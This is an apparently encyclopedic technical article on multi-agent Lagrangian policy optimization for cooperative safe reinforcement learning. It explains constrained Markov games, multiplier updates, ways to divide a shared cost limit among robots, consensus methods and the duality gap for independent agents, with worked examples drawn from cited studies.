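# Multi-Agent Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Cooperative Safe Control

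## Cooperative agents, costs and the Lagrange multiplier

Multi-agent Lagrangian policy optimization trains several controllers to work as a team. The team earns a shared reward for doing its task, and training must keep a separate measure of harm, the cost, under a limit. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which the controllers act, the environment returns numbers that score the outcome, and a training algorithm makes better-scoring actions more likely. "Lagrangian" refers to a technique from constrained optimization that puts a weight on the cost, raising it while the team is over the limit and lowering it while the team is under.

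*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes a typical case in which three warehouse robots push a large load towards a delivery point, with an obstacle in the way. Reward is progress towards the goal, and cost is contact between the load and the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues trained the robots on reward alone in a simulation with one obstacle. The load reached the goal in 75.7% of test runs, but it kept the required 2 cm of clearance in only 10.4%, and it did both in 8.8%.

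The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for contact from the reward, but the penalty's size is hard to choose. If it is too small, the robots scrape past the obstacle. If it is too large, they may stop moving, since keeping the load still avoids all contact. Hardly anyone can say in advance how many metres of progress one contact is worth. An engineer can more often say how much contact is tolerable and set that amount as the cost limit.

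### The constrained Markov game

The usual model for such a problem is the constrained Markov game: several agents act in one environment, which returns a reward and one or more costs, with a limit on each expected total cost. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set it out for cooperating agents. It has these parts:

- the agents, numbered 1 to $n$ (here, three robots);
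- the state $s$, a full description of the situation at one moment (the positions and velocities of robots and load, and where the obstacle is);
- the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$, one action per agent, all taken at the same time (three pushes);
- a probability for each starting state, and for each next state given the current state and joint action;
- a shared reward $R(s, a)$, one number for the whole team;
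- one or more costs, each with its limit;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less.

Gu and colleagues charge each agent its own individual costs, with a limit $c$ on each. Contact between a common load and an obstacle fits a shared cost better: one number $C(s, a)$ for the team, with one limit $d$. The two quantities that matter are then the expected totals under the team's joint policy $\pi$, its rule for acting:

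$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The problem is to maximize $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$.

In this definition, discounting and averaging both affect what a limit of $d$ allows. Discounting shrinks late costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a contact 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a contact now, and a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The limit applies to the average over runs, so with $d = 10$, a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth meets it exactly. For cases where single runs matter, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a constraint that requires the total cost to stay under the limit with at least a chosen probability. Most methods built on the multiplier constrain the average.

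### Policies, advantages and critics

A policy gives a probability for each action an agent could take in each situation. A neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters. The three robots have a policy each, and the joint policy multiplies them together:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$$

This is a product policy, in which each agent draws its action independently of the others, given the state or its own observation. The robots share no source of randomness when they act, so any coordination must already be in their separate policies. The formula assumes that every robot has the full state. Real robots often have only their own sensors, so Zheng and colleagues let each policy depend on that agent's observation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that when a single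 observation leaves out a lot, a policy that reacts only to the latest one can be arbitrarily worse than a policy that uses the history.

Improving a policy requires knowing which actions were better than usual. The value $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward under the current policy, and $Q(s, a)$ is the same total if the agents first take action $a$. The advantage is $A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$, and the cost advantage is defined the same way with cost in place of reward. Suppose the load is a metre from the obstacle, and the expected totals from there under the current policy are 50 for reward and 8 for cost. If pushing straight ahead now would change these totals to 53 and 20, that action has an advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 12.

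Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a real task, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict $V$. When a step from $s$ to $s'$ gives reward $r$, the quantity $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ estimates the advantage of the action just taken. Implementations usually combine several of these differences from successive steps. A constrained method needs one critic for the reward and at least one more for the cost.

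The agents do not use the critic when they act. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that the critic can therefore use global information that no single agent has. In this arrangement, called centralized training with decentralized execution, the team trains, usually in a simulator, with a centralized critic that receives the full state. Afterwards the engineer discards the critic, and each robot runs its own policy on its own observations. Amato shows that when agents have only partial views, a critic given the state alone is biased, because it averages over the different histories that the agents base their choices on. Giving the critic both state and history removes the bias.

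### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into a single objective with a non-negative multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The aim is to find the policy that maximizes this objective when $\lambda$ is set to minimize it for each policy. Gu and colleagues explain that this enforces the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ without end drives the objective to minus infinity. If a policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $\lambda = 0$ minimizes the objective and leaves just the reward. The maximization therefore selects the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

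No one runs that argument literally, since it needs an unbounded $\lambda$ for every bad policy. A primal-dual method alternates two small steps instead. One improves the policy at the current multiplier. The limit $d$ is a constant and has no influence on this step, which amounts to using the combined advantage $A_R - \lambda A_C$ wherever ordinary training would use the reward advantage. The other step adjusts the multiplier at a learning rate $\eta$:

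$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

So the limit affects the policy only through $\lambda$. In this example, $d = 10$, $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and three successive batches of runs have average costs of 30, 18 and 8. The last column is for the action of pushing straight ahead, with its advantage fixed at 3 and its cost advantage at 12 for simplicity.

| Measured cost | New multiplier | Combined advantage, 3 − 12λ |
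|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 3.00 |
| 30 | max(0, 0 + 0.01 × 20) = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | max(0, 0.20 + 0.01 × 8) = 0.28 | −0.36 |
| 8 | max(0, 0.28 − 0.01 × 2) = 0.26 | −0.12 |

After the second update, the straight push's combined advantage turns negative, and training starts to make the push less likely. The third batch's cost is 2 below the limit, but the multiplier falls only slightly because it has accumulated all the earlier excess. If the cost stayed at 8, the multiplier would take 13 more updates to return to zero, but only one more to reach 0.24, where the straight push's combined advantage is positive again.

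A policy under its limit will therefore tend to drift back towards it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports this pattern on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose joints are divided among several agents. Average cost was zero after 100,000 interactions with the environment, then grew as the policy used the slack to gain reward. With two agents driving four joints each, the average cost exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions before coming back. An engineer who wants a safety margin has to build it into $d$. The team may also exceed the limit while it learns because, as Zheng and colleagues note, a finite number of these updates does not enforce the constraint at each iteration. This matters a great deal if the learning happens on real machines.

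### Keeping each update small

Advantages describe the policy that collected the data, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. A trust region limits that movement, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \log(p/q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the action probabilities before and after an update. It is zero when the probabilities are unchanged and about 0.02 when two equally likely actions shift to 60% and 40%. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that the new policy's true return is at least the estimate from old data minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state. The constant is so large (39,600 times the largest advantage when $\gamma = 0.99$) that maximizing this bound would produce tiny steps. Their practical algorithm instead maximizes the estimate while keeping the average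 KL divergence, over the states the old policy visits, below a chosen $\delta$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a single-agent method that MACPO extends to teams, applies the same kind of bound to updates that must also respect a cost limit.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, work with the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximize the average of

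$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where clip holds $r$ between the two bounds and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once $r$ passes 1.2, as it does when a probability rises from 0.5 to above 0.6. For a negative advantage, it stops growing once $r$ falls below 0.8. The minimum keeps mistakes correctable: if a good action has become less likely, with $r = 0.7$, the unclipped term applies and still pushes its probability back up. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a KL penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping is still not a true trust region. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, it removes the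 incentive to move further but does not cap the ratio or the KL divergence.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) trains a team of agents using PPO with a centralized critic. Its clipped objective multiplies each agent's own probability ratio by an advantage from that critic. Amato describes some form of MAPPO as still the most widely used method with a centralized critic. The benefit of the centralized critic depends on the task. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with a version whose critics received only each player's own observations. Two players averaged 23.89 points with the centralized critic and 24.00 without it, while five players averaged 23.04 with it and 20.75 without it. The two versions did about equally well on most of their StarCraft battles. Replacing the reward advantage with $A_R - \lambda A_C$ gives the basic constrained version, which MAPPO-Lagrangian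 builds on.

### Why a team is harder than one agent

In a team, each agent's cost depends on what the others do, whereas a single agent's cost depends on its own policy and an environment whose rules stay fixed. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, when either decision alone would be harmless. The effect can also be delayed. A car that runs a red light may hit nobody, but the traffic it disrupts can endanger other drivers a little later. In their formal model, an agent's cost at any step depends only on the state and its own action, but its total cost depends on all the agents because together they determine the next state.

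The agents also update their policies at the same time. Suppose the load has to pass 30 cm further to the left, and each robot learns from the same batch of runs to add enough force to move it 30 cm on its own. Each correction would be right if the other two robots kept pushing as before. Together, the three corrections may move the load 90 cm, perhaps into a shelf on the other side.

Clipping each agent separately does not prevent this, because under a product policy the ratios multiply. If three robots each raise the probability of a sideways push from 0.5 to 0.6, each ratio is 1.2, at the edge of the clipping range. But the probability that all three push sideways rises from 0.125 to 0.216, a ratio of 1.73. With ten agents, the ratio would be 6.2. The critics also become less accurate, because their predictions are based on how teammates used to behave. Amato finds that a centralized critic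 adjusts more easily to such changes than separate local ones, but makes policy updates noisier.

A shared cost also makes it harder to give each robot the right correction. In Zheng and colleagues' example, when the load touches the obstacle, the multiplier rises for the whole team, and the basic method gives all three robots the same cost advantage. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep driving towards the goal, but the identical cost advantage gives them conflicting corrections, and the load stops in front of the obstacle.

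## Choosing whose cost to limit and how to share a limit

An engineer can measure one cost on the load and assign it to every robot, or assign each robot its own cost, such as the temperature of its motors. This choice comes before training and determines the number of multipliers, since each constraint needs exactly one, and how closely the agents have to coordinate to stay within a limit.

### Individual, shared and mean costs

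An individual cost suits events that clearly belong to one agent, such as an overheated motor or an empty battery. Each agent's limit needs its own multiplier, so three robots that each have a temperature limit and a battery limit need six multipliers.

Some harms can't be attributed to a single agent. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains two four-legged robots to carry a bar through tight passages. Its cost adds 1 whenever the robots command velocities in opposite directions along the bar, and 5 for every detection point on the robots that registers a collision. Neither velocity command is wrong on its own, and when one robot hits a wall, the other may have dragged it there by the bar. A shared cost fits this case, and it needs only one multiplier however many agents there are.

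A team mean lies between the two. Each agent measures its own cost, but the limit applies to the average over all agents. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) uses this model. It suits a shared budget, such as electricity from one grid, where only the total matters. It is a poor choice when every agent needs protection. For example, three agents with costs of 0, 0 and 6 meet a mean limit of 2, although the third agent's cost is three times that limit.

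| Type of cost | What the limit applies to | Multipliers for n agents | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each agent's own expected cost | n for each kind of event | The event has one clear owner |
| Shared | One cost measured on the whole team | 1 | The harm depends on several agents at once |
| Team mean | The average of the agents' own costs | 1 | The agents draw on a common budget |

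One task can combine several types of limit. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes a district of buildings with solar panels and batteries, where one agent per building decides how much energy to take from the grid. On average, the buildings' total grid use must stay below a percentage of peak demand. Each building must also meet all of its own demand in the long run, though it may postpone some. With 20 buildings, there are 21 multipliers. The buildings have to agree on the multiplier for grid use, but each building updates the multiplier for its own unmet demand independently. In the policy update, a building's combined advantage is the reward advantage minus two cost advantages, each weighted by its multiplier.

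### Average limits and peak limits

All of these limits apply to an average, whereas a peak limit must hold at every step. *CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for teams that face both kinds of limit. In one of its tasks, data must be routed to vehicles, either directly from a base station or through a neighbouring vehicle. The delay on each vehicle's connection may never exceed a set maximum, and the average delay across the network must stay within a stricter limit.

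A peak limit is hard to enforce with a multiplier because it amounts to a separate constraint at every step. CMIX instead subtracts a large fixed penalty from the reward, and from the scores that track the average limits, whenever a step breaks a peak limit. A policy that breaks a peak limit therefore scores worse on every measure. CMIX does not learn multipliers for the average limits either. It turns the reward into one more limit, "at least δ", where δ follows a running average of the reward that the team achieves. It then searches for the policy whose worst margin across all the limits is largest. If the reward is 4 above its target and delay is 1 over its limit, training focuses on reducing delay.

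Liu and colleagues tested two versions of their method. CMIX-M combines the agents' value estimates using a separate network for each limit, while CMIX-S uses a single network for all limits. In a grid game, the agents had to reach the bottom row past moving blockers, never enter a trap, and keep their average travel cost at or below 0.3. Both versions brought trap entries close to zero. CMIX-M also met the limit on average travel cost, but CMIX-S ended slightly above it. In the routing task, with 30 to 60 vehicles, both versions met both kinds of limit and CMIX-S earned the higher reward.

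Violations are rare but still possible. With a fixed penalty, one must also choose its size again, although here it only has to be large enough and need not match how bad a violation really is. Gu and colleagues object that CMIX gives no rigorous guarantee of safety during training. *DePAint* (2023) later addressed peak and average limits together in a decentralized algorithm.

Zheng and colleagues use an ordinary multiplier to limit the worst violation in a run. Each step's cost is the amount by which its violation exceeds the worst one so far in that run. Suppose the load comes too close to an obstacle by 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 cm at successive steps. The costs are then 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst violation, 5. They don't discount these costs, so a late peak counts in full. The cost critics need the running maximum as an extra input, because a 3 cm violation adds nothing to the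 total after a 5 cm one but adds 3 if it is the first. The limit applies to the worst violation of each run, averaged over runs, so a single run can still exceed it.

Setting the limit on a non-negative cost to zero turns the average limit into a ban, because an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if practically all of them are zero. But the measured cost can then never be below the limit, so the multiplier can never decrease, and any increase caused by high-cost runs early in training is permanent.

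### When every agent spends the same slack

Simultaneous updates can overshoot a shared limit if each agent checks the limit separately. Suppose three agents each add 1 to a shared cost whose limit is 6. The total is 3, which leaves a slack of 3. If each agent plans to use all of the slack, all three raise their contributions from 1 to 4, and the cost reaches 12, twice the limit.

The opposite happens when the team is over the limit. If three agents each contribute a cost of 3, the total is 9, which is 3 over the limit. Each agent then cuts its own cost by the full 3, and the total falls to 0.

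If contributions add up and each of $n$ agents makes a change large enough to close the whole gap to the limit $d$, a cost $J$ becomes $J + n(d - J)$. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by $1 - n$. With one agent, the cost lands exactly on the limit. With two, it lands equally far on the other side each round, so it oscillates forever. With three, the distance also doubles each round, so if the limit is 6, a cost of 9 drops to 0 and then jumps to 18.

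Real updates are milder than this. A trust region keeps an agent from using up a large slack in one update, and in theory a small enough KL radius also keeps that update from violating its teammates' limits. A common multiplier also changes only slightly after each batch. But neither determines how much each agent should correct.

### Dividing the slack

The simplest remedy is to give each agent an equal share of the slack. In the example, each may then add 1, and the cost rises from 3 to 6. If the cost is 9 instead, each must remove 1, which brings it back to 6.

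Lei and colleagues divide the slack unequally between their two robots, $a$ and $b$:

$$c_a + c_b = d - J_C(\pi)$$

For this to work, the two robots' effects on cost have to add up to the team's. They do if the cost advantage of the second robot to update takes the first robot's action into account:

$$A_C(s, a^1, a^2) = A_C^1(s, a^1) + A_C^2(s, a^1, a^2)$$

Here 1 and 2 give the order in which the robots update. Suppose the expected cost from some state is 8. The first robot's push would raise it to 11, averaged over the second robot's usual actions, and the second robot's actual move then lowers it to 9. The first robot contributes 3 and the second −2, which add up to the team's cost advantage of 1. If each robot keeps its predicted change within its own part of the slack, and the updates are small enough for the predictions to hold, the team stays within the limit.

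Training then repeats these steps:

1. A search procedure proposes $c_a$, and $c_b$ is whatever remains of the slack.
2. The robots update in random order, using PPO clipping. Each has its own multiplier, which rises when the robot's predicted cost change is above its part and falls when it is below. One constraint has now become two, with two multipliers.
3. The search procedure receives a score for the resulting joint policy, $w_1 J_R - w_2 J_C$.

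Bayesian optimization chooses how to split the cost limit among the robots. It fits a statistical model to recent splits and their scores, then uses the model to predict the score of an untried split and the uncertainty of that prediction. It picks the split with the largest expected improvement over the best recent one. It discards older scores because they came from policies that no longer exist. The engineer has to choose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which again means setting the tradeoff between reward and cost by hand, though this affects only the split and not the total limit. Lei and colleagues suggest that an uneven split also encourages the robots to take on different roles, because the robot with the larger share can make bolder updates and may start to lead.

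The simulated test used a gate 1.5 m wide and 30 runs per method. A run counts as an arrival if the robots reach the target in time without a collision.

| Method | Collisions | Arrivals | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched split | 0% | 100% | 18.3 s |
| Equal split | 6.7% | 53.3% | 26.8 s |
| MACPO with allocated limits | 0% | 6.7% | 32.0 s |
| HAPPO, cost as a fixed penalty | 83.3% | 16.7% | – |
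| MAPPO, cost as a fixed penalty | 90.0% | 10.0% | – |

HAPPO is a version of PPO that updates agents one after another. The searched split led to arrival in 30 runs and the equal split in 16, a difference too large to be luck. The difference in collisions, none against two, proves little. MACPO also received allocated limits but arrived only twice, so dividing the slack well is not enough by itself. The physical robots later carried a 1.2 m bar through a 1.2 m wide gate by changing from side by side to single file. Lei and colleagues describe these trials but give no success rates.

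This method needs communication only during training, when the computer running the search collects both robots' results and assigns each robot its share of the limit. The robots then act on their own policies. The search is easy with two robots because one number determines the split. Ten robots would need nine numbers, and testing each split takes a round of training.

Agents can share a limit without fixing the parts in advance if they update one after another and each accounts for what the earlier ones did. Okawa and colleagues built IsCPO (2023) this way for shared costs. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the agents update in random order, and each passes information about its optimization to those after it. In the example with a slack of 3, the first agent might use 2 and the second 1, leaving none for the third, so the cost stops at 6. Each agent must wait for the previous agent's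 message, so the updates cannot run in parallel. Changing the order lets every agent have a turn going first. However, when the team is over the limit, the first agent may remove the whole excess even if another agent caused it, because IsCPO does not attribute the violation to any agent.

### Local multipliers on a coordination graph

Dividing the slack determines what each agent may do in an update, but the agents still act independently afterwards. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) lets them coordinate each action as well. A coordination graph links agents whose actions affect each other, and here it links every pair. All pairs share one network, which estimates the future reward and the future cost of each combination of two actions. The agents use the multiplier to combine these estimates only when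 they choose an action, so a new multiplier changes their behaviour at once.

The agents exchange messages to find a good joint action without trying every combination. For each action agent 1 could take, the message from its pair with agent 2 gives the best value the pair could reach if agent 2 responded well, including the values in messages to agent 2 from its other pairs. After several rounds, each agent adds up the values in its messages for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The agents must therefore communicate at every step while they act, not just in training, and ten agents form 45 pairs. The result is no longer a product policy, because each agent's choice depends on messages from the others.

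During training, each agent keeps a local multiplier and adjusts it after every episode based on the cost it observed. The team then uses the average of these multipliers to choose actions. When no multiplier is at its upper or lower bound, the average changes by the learning rate times the difference between the mean cost and the limit. It therefore behaves like a single multiplier on the team's mean cost, and the agents do not each correct the whole excess. A central coordinator still has to collect and average the multipliers, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues leave a version without one to future work.

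Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method with 3 to 10 simulated agents that had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. With three agents, it covered 70–82% of the landmarks at 93–99% safety, a combination that none of the compared methods reached. With ten, plain MAPPO covered about as much at some settings, though its results varied more from run to run. But they set $\lambda$ by hand in these tests, trying a range of values. The results therefore show that the network can trade reward against cost without retraining, but give little evidence of whether the local multipliers would have settled at a value that meets a limit.

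The method's theory also assumes that each agent's next position depends only on its own action, which is false for robots that hold the same load. The proof that the average multiplier converges requires some policy that stays strictly inside the limit. The experiments don't meet this condition, because they set the limit at zero collisions and no policy can have fewer.

### Averaging with neighbours

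Agents can also agree on a multiplier without a central computer by repeatedly averaging their values with those of their neighbours in a communication network. Kahe and Kebriaei use this method for limits on a team mean. Each agent updates its own copy of the multiplier by taking a weighted average of its copy and its neighbours' copies, then adding the learning rate times the difference between its own cost and the limit.

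In an example with three agents in a line, agents 1 and 3 can each communicate only with agent 2. The agents' costs are 5, 3 and 1, and their total of 9 exceeds the limit of 6, or a mean of 2 per agent. Each agent gives a weight of one third to each neighbour and the remaining weight to itself. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Agent | Old multiplier | After averaging | Own cost minus limit | New multiplier |
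|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |

Averaging brings the copies closer together and leaves their mean at 0.3. The local corrections then move the mean to 0.4, exactly as a single central multiplier would move, although no agent had access to the total cost. The copies still differ after this round because the agents' costs are so unequal.

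Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the differences eventually disappear if the learning rates shrink over time, with the multipliers' rate shrinking fastest. Their proof bounds the typical difference by a constant times the current learning rate, so an engineer who keeps the rate fixed should expect some differences to remain. They also show that the limits hold if the common multiplier settles strictly inside its allowed range. This guarantee does not cover a multiplier stuck at its upper bound. The convergence result applies to critics that are linear in a fixed set of features, not to the neural networks that most robot controllers use.

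Each agent sends its neighbours one multiplier per constraint and its critic weights. The agents' costs stay private, which may matter to households or companies on a common grid. However, every agent has to observe the full state and all agents' actions, which can be harder to arrange in a large network than averaging values with neighbours.

Agreeing on a multiplier does not help when each agent has a separate limit on a cost that depends on what everyone does. Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this case in 2021 with Safe Dec-PG. Here each agent keeps its costs and multipliers to itself, and the agents agree on the policies instead. Every agent stores a copy of the whole team's policy parameters. In each round, it does the following:

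1. It averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a step along its current estimate of the team's gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters improves the team's objective.
2. It collects runs and computes the gradient of its own reward and its own weighted costs.
3. It averages its estimate of the team's gradient with its neighbours' estimates and adds the change in its own gradient since the last round.
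4. It updates its own multipliers from its own costs.

The third step spreads the effect of each agent's constraints through the network. When an agent is close to or over its limit, its gradient changes. Averaging passes that change to the other agents, which adjust their policies without learning what the constraint was.

The messages are much larger than a few multipliers. In the navigation test, Lu and colleagues gave each of five agents a small policy network with about 1,000 parameters. In every round, each agent sends each neighbour a copy of all five policies and a gradient estimate of the same size, about 10,000 numbers in total, and this amount grows with the size of the team. Like Kahe and Kebriaei, they assume that every agent observes all states and actions. They prove that the number of rounds needed to get within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point, where small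 changes no longer help, grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the tolerance can take 16 times as many rounds.

In the test, the agents kept much further apart than with a similar method that ignored the constraints, and earned about the same reward. This shows that the constraints had an effect, but it does not measure how much the team lost by doing without a central trainer. Gu and colleagues object that consensus effectively forces neighbouring agents to share parameters, which could lead to worse policies. The objection does not quite fit the problem as Lu and colleagues state it, because their agents agree on one list that contains a separate set of parameters for each agent. Two agents can therefore hold identical lists and still behave differently.

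## What a multiplier can achieve when agents act independently

However a team sets its multipliers, training relies on the assumption that, at some value of the multiplier, the best policy within the limit is also optimal for the Lagrangian. This holds for a single agent but can fail for a team whose agents draw their actions independently. Training may then swing between policies that are too risky and policies that are too cautious.

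### Strong duality

A policy within the limit has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward, because any slack adds to it. For any $\lambda$, the highest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore at least the highest reward within the limit. Every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on what the team can earn, and the dual value $D^*$ is the lowest of these bounds:

$$D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) \;\ \ge\;\ P^* = \max_{\pi:\, J_C(\pi) \le d} J_R(\pi)$$

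The difference $D^* - P^*$ is the duality gap. Strong duality means that the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for one agent, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition). The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, which is how often each state and action occur together, with later steps counting for less. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies.

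Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and a bold one earns 30 at a cost of 16. A single agent can always reproduce the average of their occupation measures by choosing actions in each state in the proportions given by that average. The resulting policy earns 20 at a cost of 10. The achievable pairs of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, so every point on the line between two achievable pairs is also achievable. If we plot the best reward against the cost limit, the curve never bends upwards. At any point on the curve, a straight line can touch it without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier for that limit.

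Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, but the resulting error is small. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the occupation measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

### A two-agent game with a gap

In the following game, two agents each choose 0 or 1, once and at the same time. The limit on expected cost is 0.5.

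| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 1, cost 1 |

With a shared coin, both agents can choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Their average reward and average cost are then both 0.5. No policy within the cost limit earns a higher average reward, because the reward never exceeds the cost.

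Without the coin, let agent 1 choose 1 with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. The team avoids cost only if both choose 0, so

$$J_R = pq, \qquad J_C = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

The limit requires $(1-p)(1-q) \ge 0.5$. For any fixed value of $(1-p)(1-q)$, $pq$ is highest when $p = q$. The best choice is therefore $p = q = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293$, which earns $0.293^2 \approx 0.086$, about a sixth of what the agents would get with the coin.

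The dual value is the minimum over $\lambda$ of the highest Lagrangian. Both choosing 1 gives $1 - 0.5\lambda$, both choosing 0 gives $0.5\lambda$, and a mismatch gives $-0.5\lambda$. Randomizing cannot beat the best of these, so the highest Lagrangian is the larger of $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and $0.5\lambda$. This maximum is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where both expressions equal 0.5. The duality gap is therefore $0.5 - 0.086 = 0.414$.

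At $\lambda = 1$, the Lagrangian simplifies to 0.5 minus the probability of a mismatch. Independent agents can rule out mismatches only if both always choose 0 or both always choose 1, so these are the only two product policies that maximize it. Always choosing 0 earns no reward, and always choosing 1 incurs twice the allowed cost. The best independent policy within the limit, $p = q = 0.293$, has a Lagrangian of only 0.086, compared with the maximum of 0.5.

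The size of the gap depends on the limit:

| Cost limit | Best reward with a shared coin | Best reward without it | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.232 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.414 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 |

As the limit loosens, reward rises in a straight line with the coin, but without it, reward follows a curve that rises slowly at first and then steeply. A straight line that never goes below this curve can touch it only at the two ends.

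### What training does in the game

Suppose the agents find the best joint action at each multiplier, the learning rate is 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.98. Both choose 1, the cost is 0.5 over the limit, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.03. Both then choose 0, the cost is 0.5 under the limit, $\lambda$ returns to 0.98, and the cycle repeats. Too large a multiplier step can also cause swings, but here the policy would still jump between extremes with a smaller step, which would only keep $\lambda$ closer to 1.

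Agents that learn by small individual changes can swing more slowly and much further. Suppose exploration keeps each agent's probability of choosing 1 between 0.01 and 0.99, and both are at 0.99. If one agent chooses 1 less often, it mostly creates mismatches, which cost as much as both choosing 1 and earn nothing, so the change increases the Lagrangian only once $\lambda$ exceeds 99. After both probabilities have dropped to 0.01, $\lambda$ has to fall to about 0.01 before either agent can increase the Lagrangian by choosing 1 more often.

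The best independent policy is an equilibrium at $\lambda \approx 0.414$, where neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. This equilibrium is unstable because if both agents choose 1 slightly more often, each gains by choosing it even more often. Under ordinary gradient steps, no learning rate for the standard multiplier update makes it stable.

### Why independence breaks the proof

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identified the general cause. An occupation measure $\nu$ can come from a product policy only if it meets an extra condition. For two agents, the condition is

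$$\nu(s, a^1, a^2)\,\nu(s) = \nu(s, a^1)\,\nu(s, a^2)$$

where leaving out an action means adding up over all its values. In the game, "both always 1" meets this condition, since $1 \times 1 = 1 \times 1$, and so does "both always 0". Their average is the shared coin, under which both choose 1 half the time. The left side is then 0.5, but the right side is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. So the average of two allowed occupation measures need not be allowed, and the proof for one agent no longer applies.

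The difficulty comes from requiring agents to act independently while meeting a cost limit. Without the cost limit, a team always has a deterministic optimal policy, which agents can follow without shared randomness. Without the independence condition, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. With both requirements, the problem has quadratic equality constraints, and Chen and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind. They also show that a gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to draw their actions jointly.

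Chen and colleagues give an example in which two agents repeat a matching game forever with $\gamma = 0.5$. The agents earn 1 at each step if they choose the same action. They must reach a discounted total of at least 1/8 for steps on which both choose 0, and the same for steps on which both choose 1. The dual value is 2. In the best product policy, each agent independently chooses 0 with probability 1/4, or each does so with probability 3/4. This earns 5/4, so the gap is 3/4. When Chen and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on this example, the team alternated between always choosing 0 and always choosing 1, and each of these policies fails one of the two requirements.

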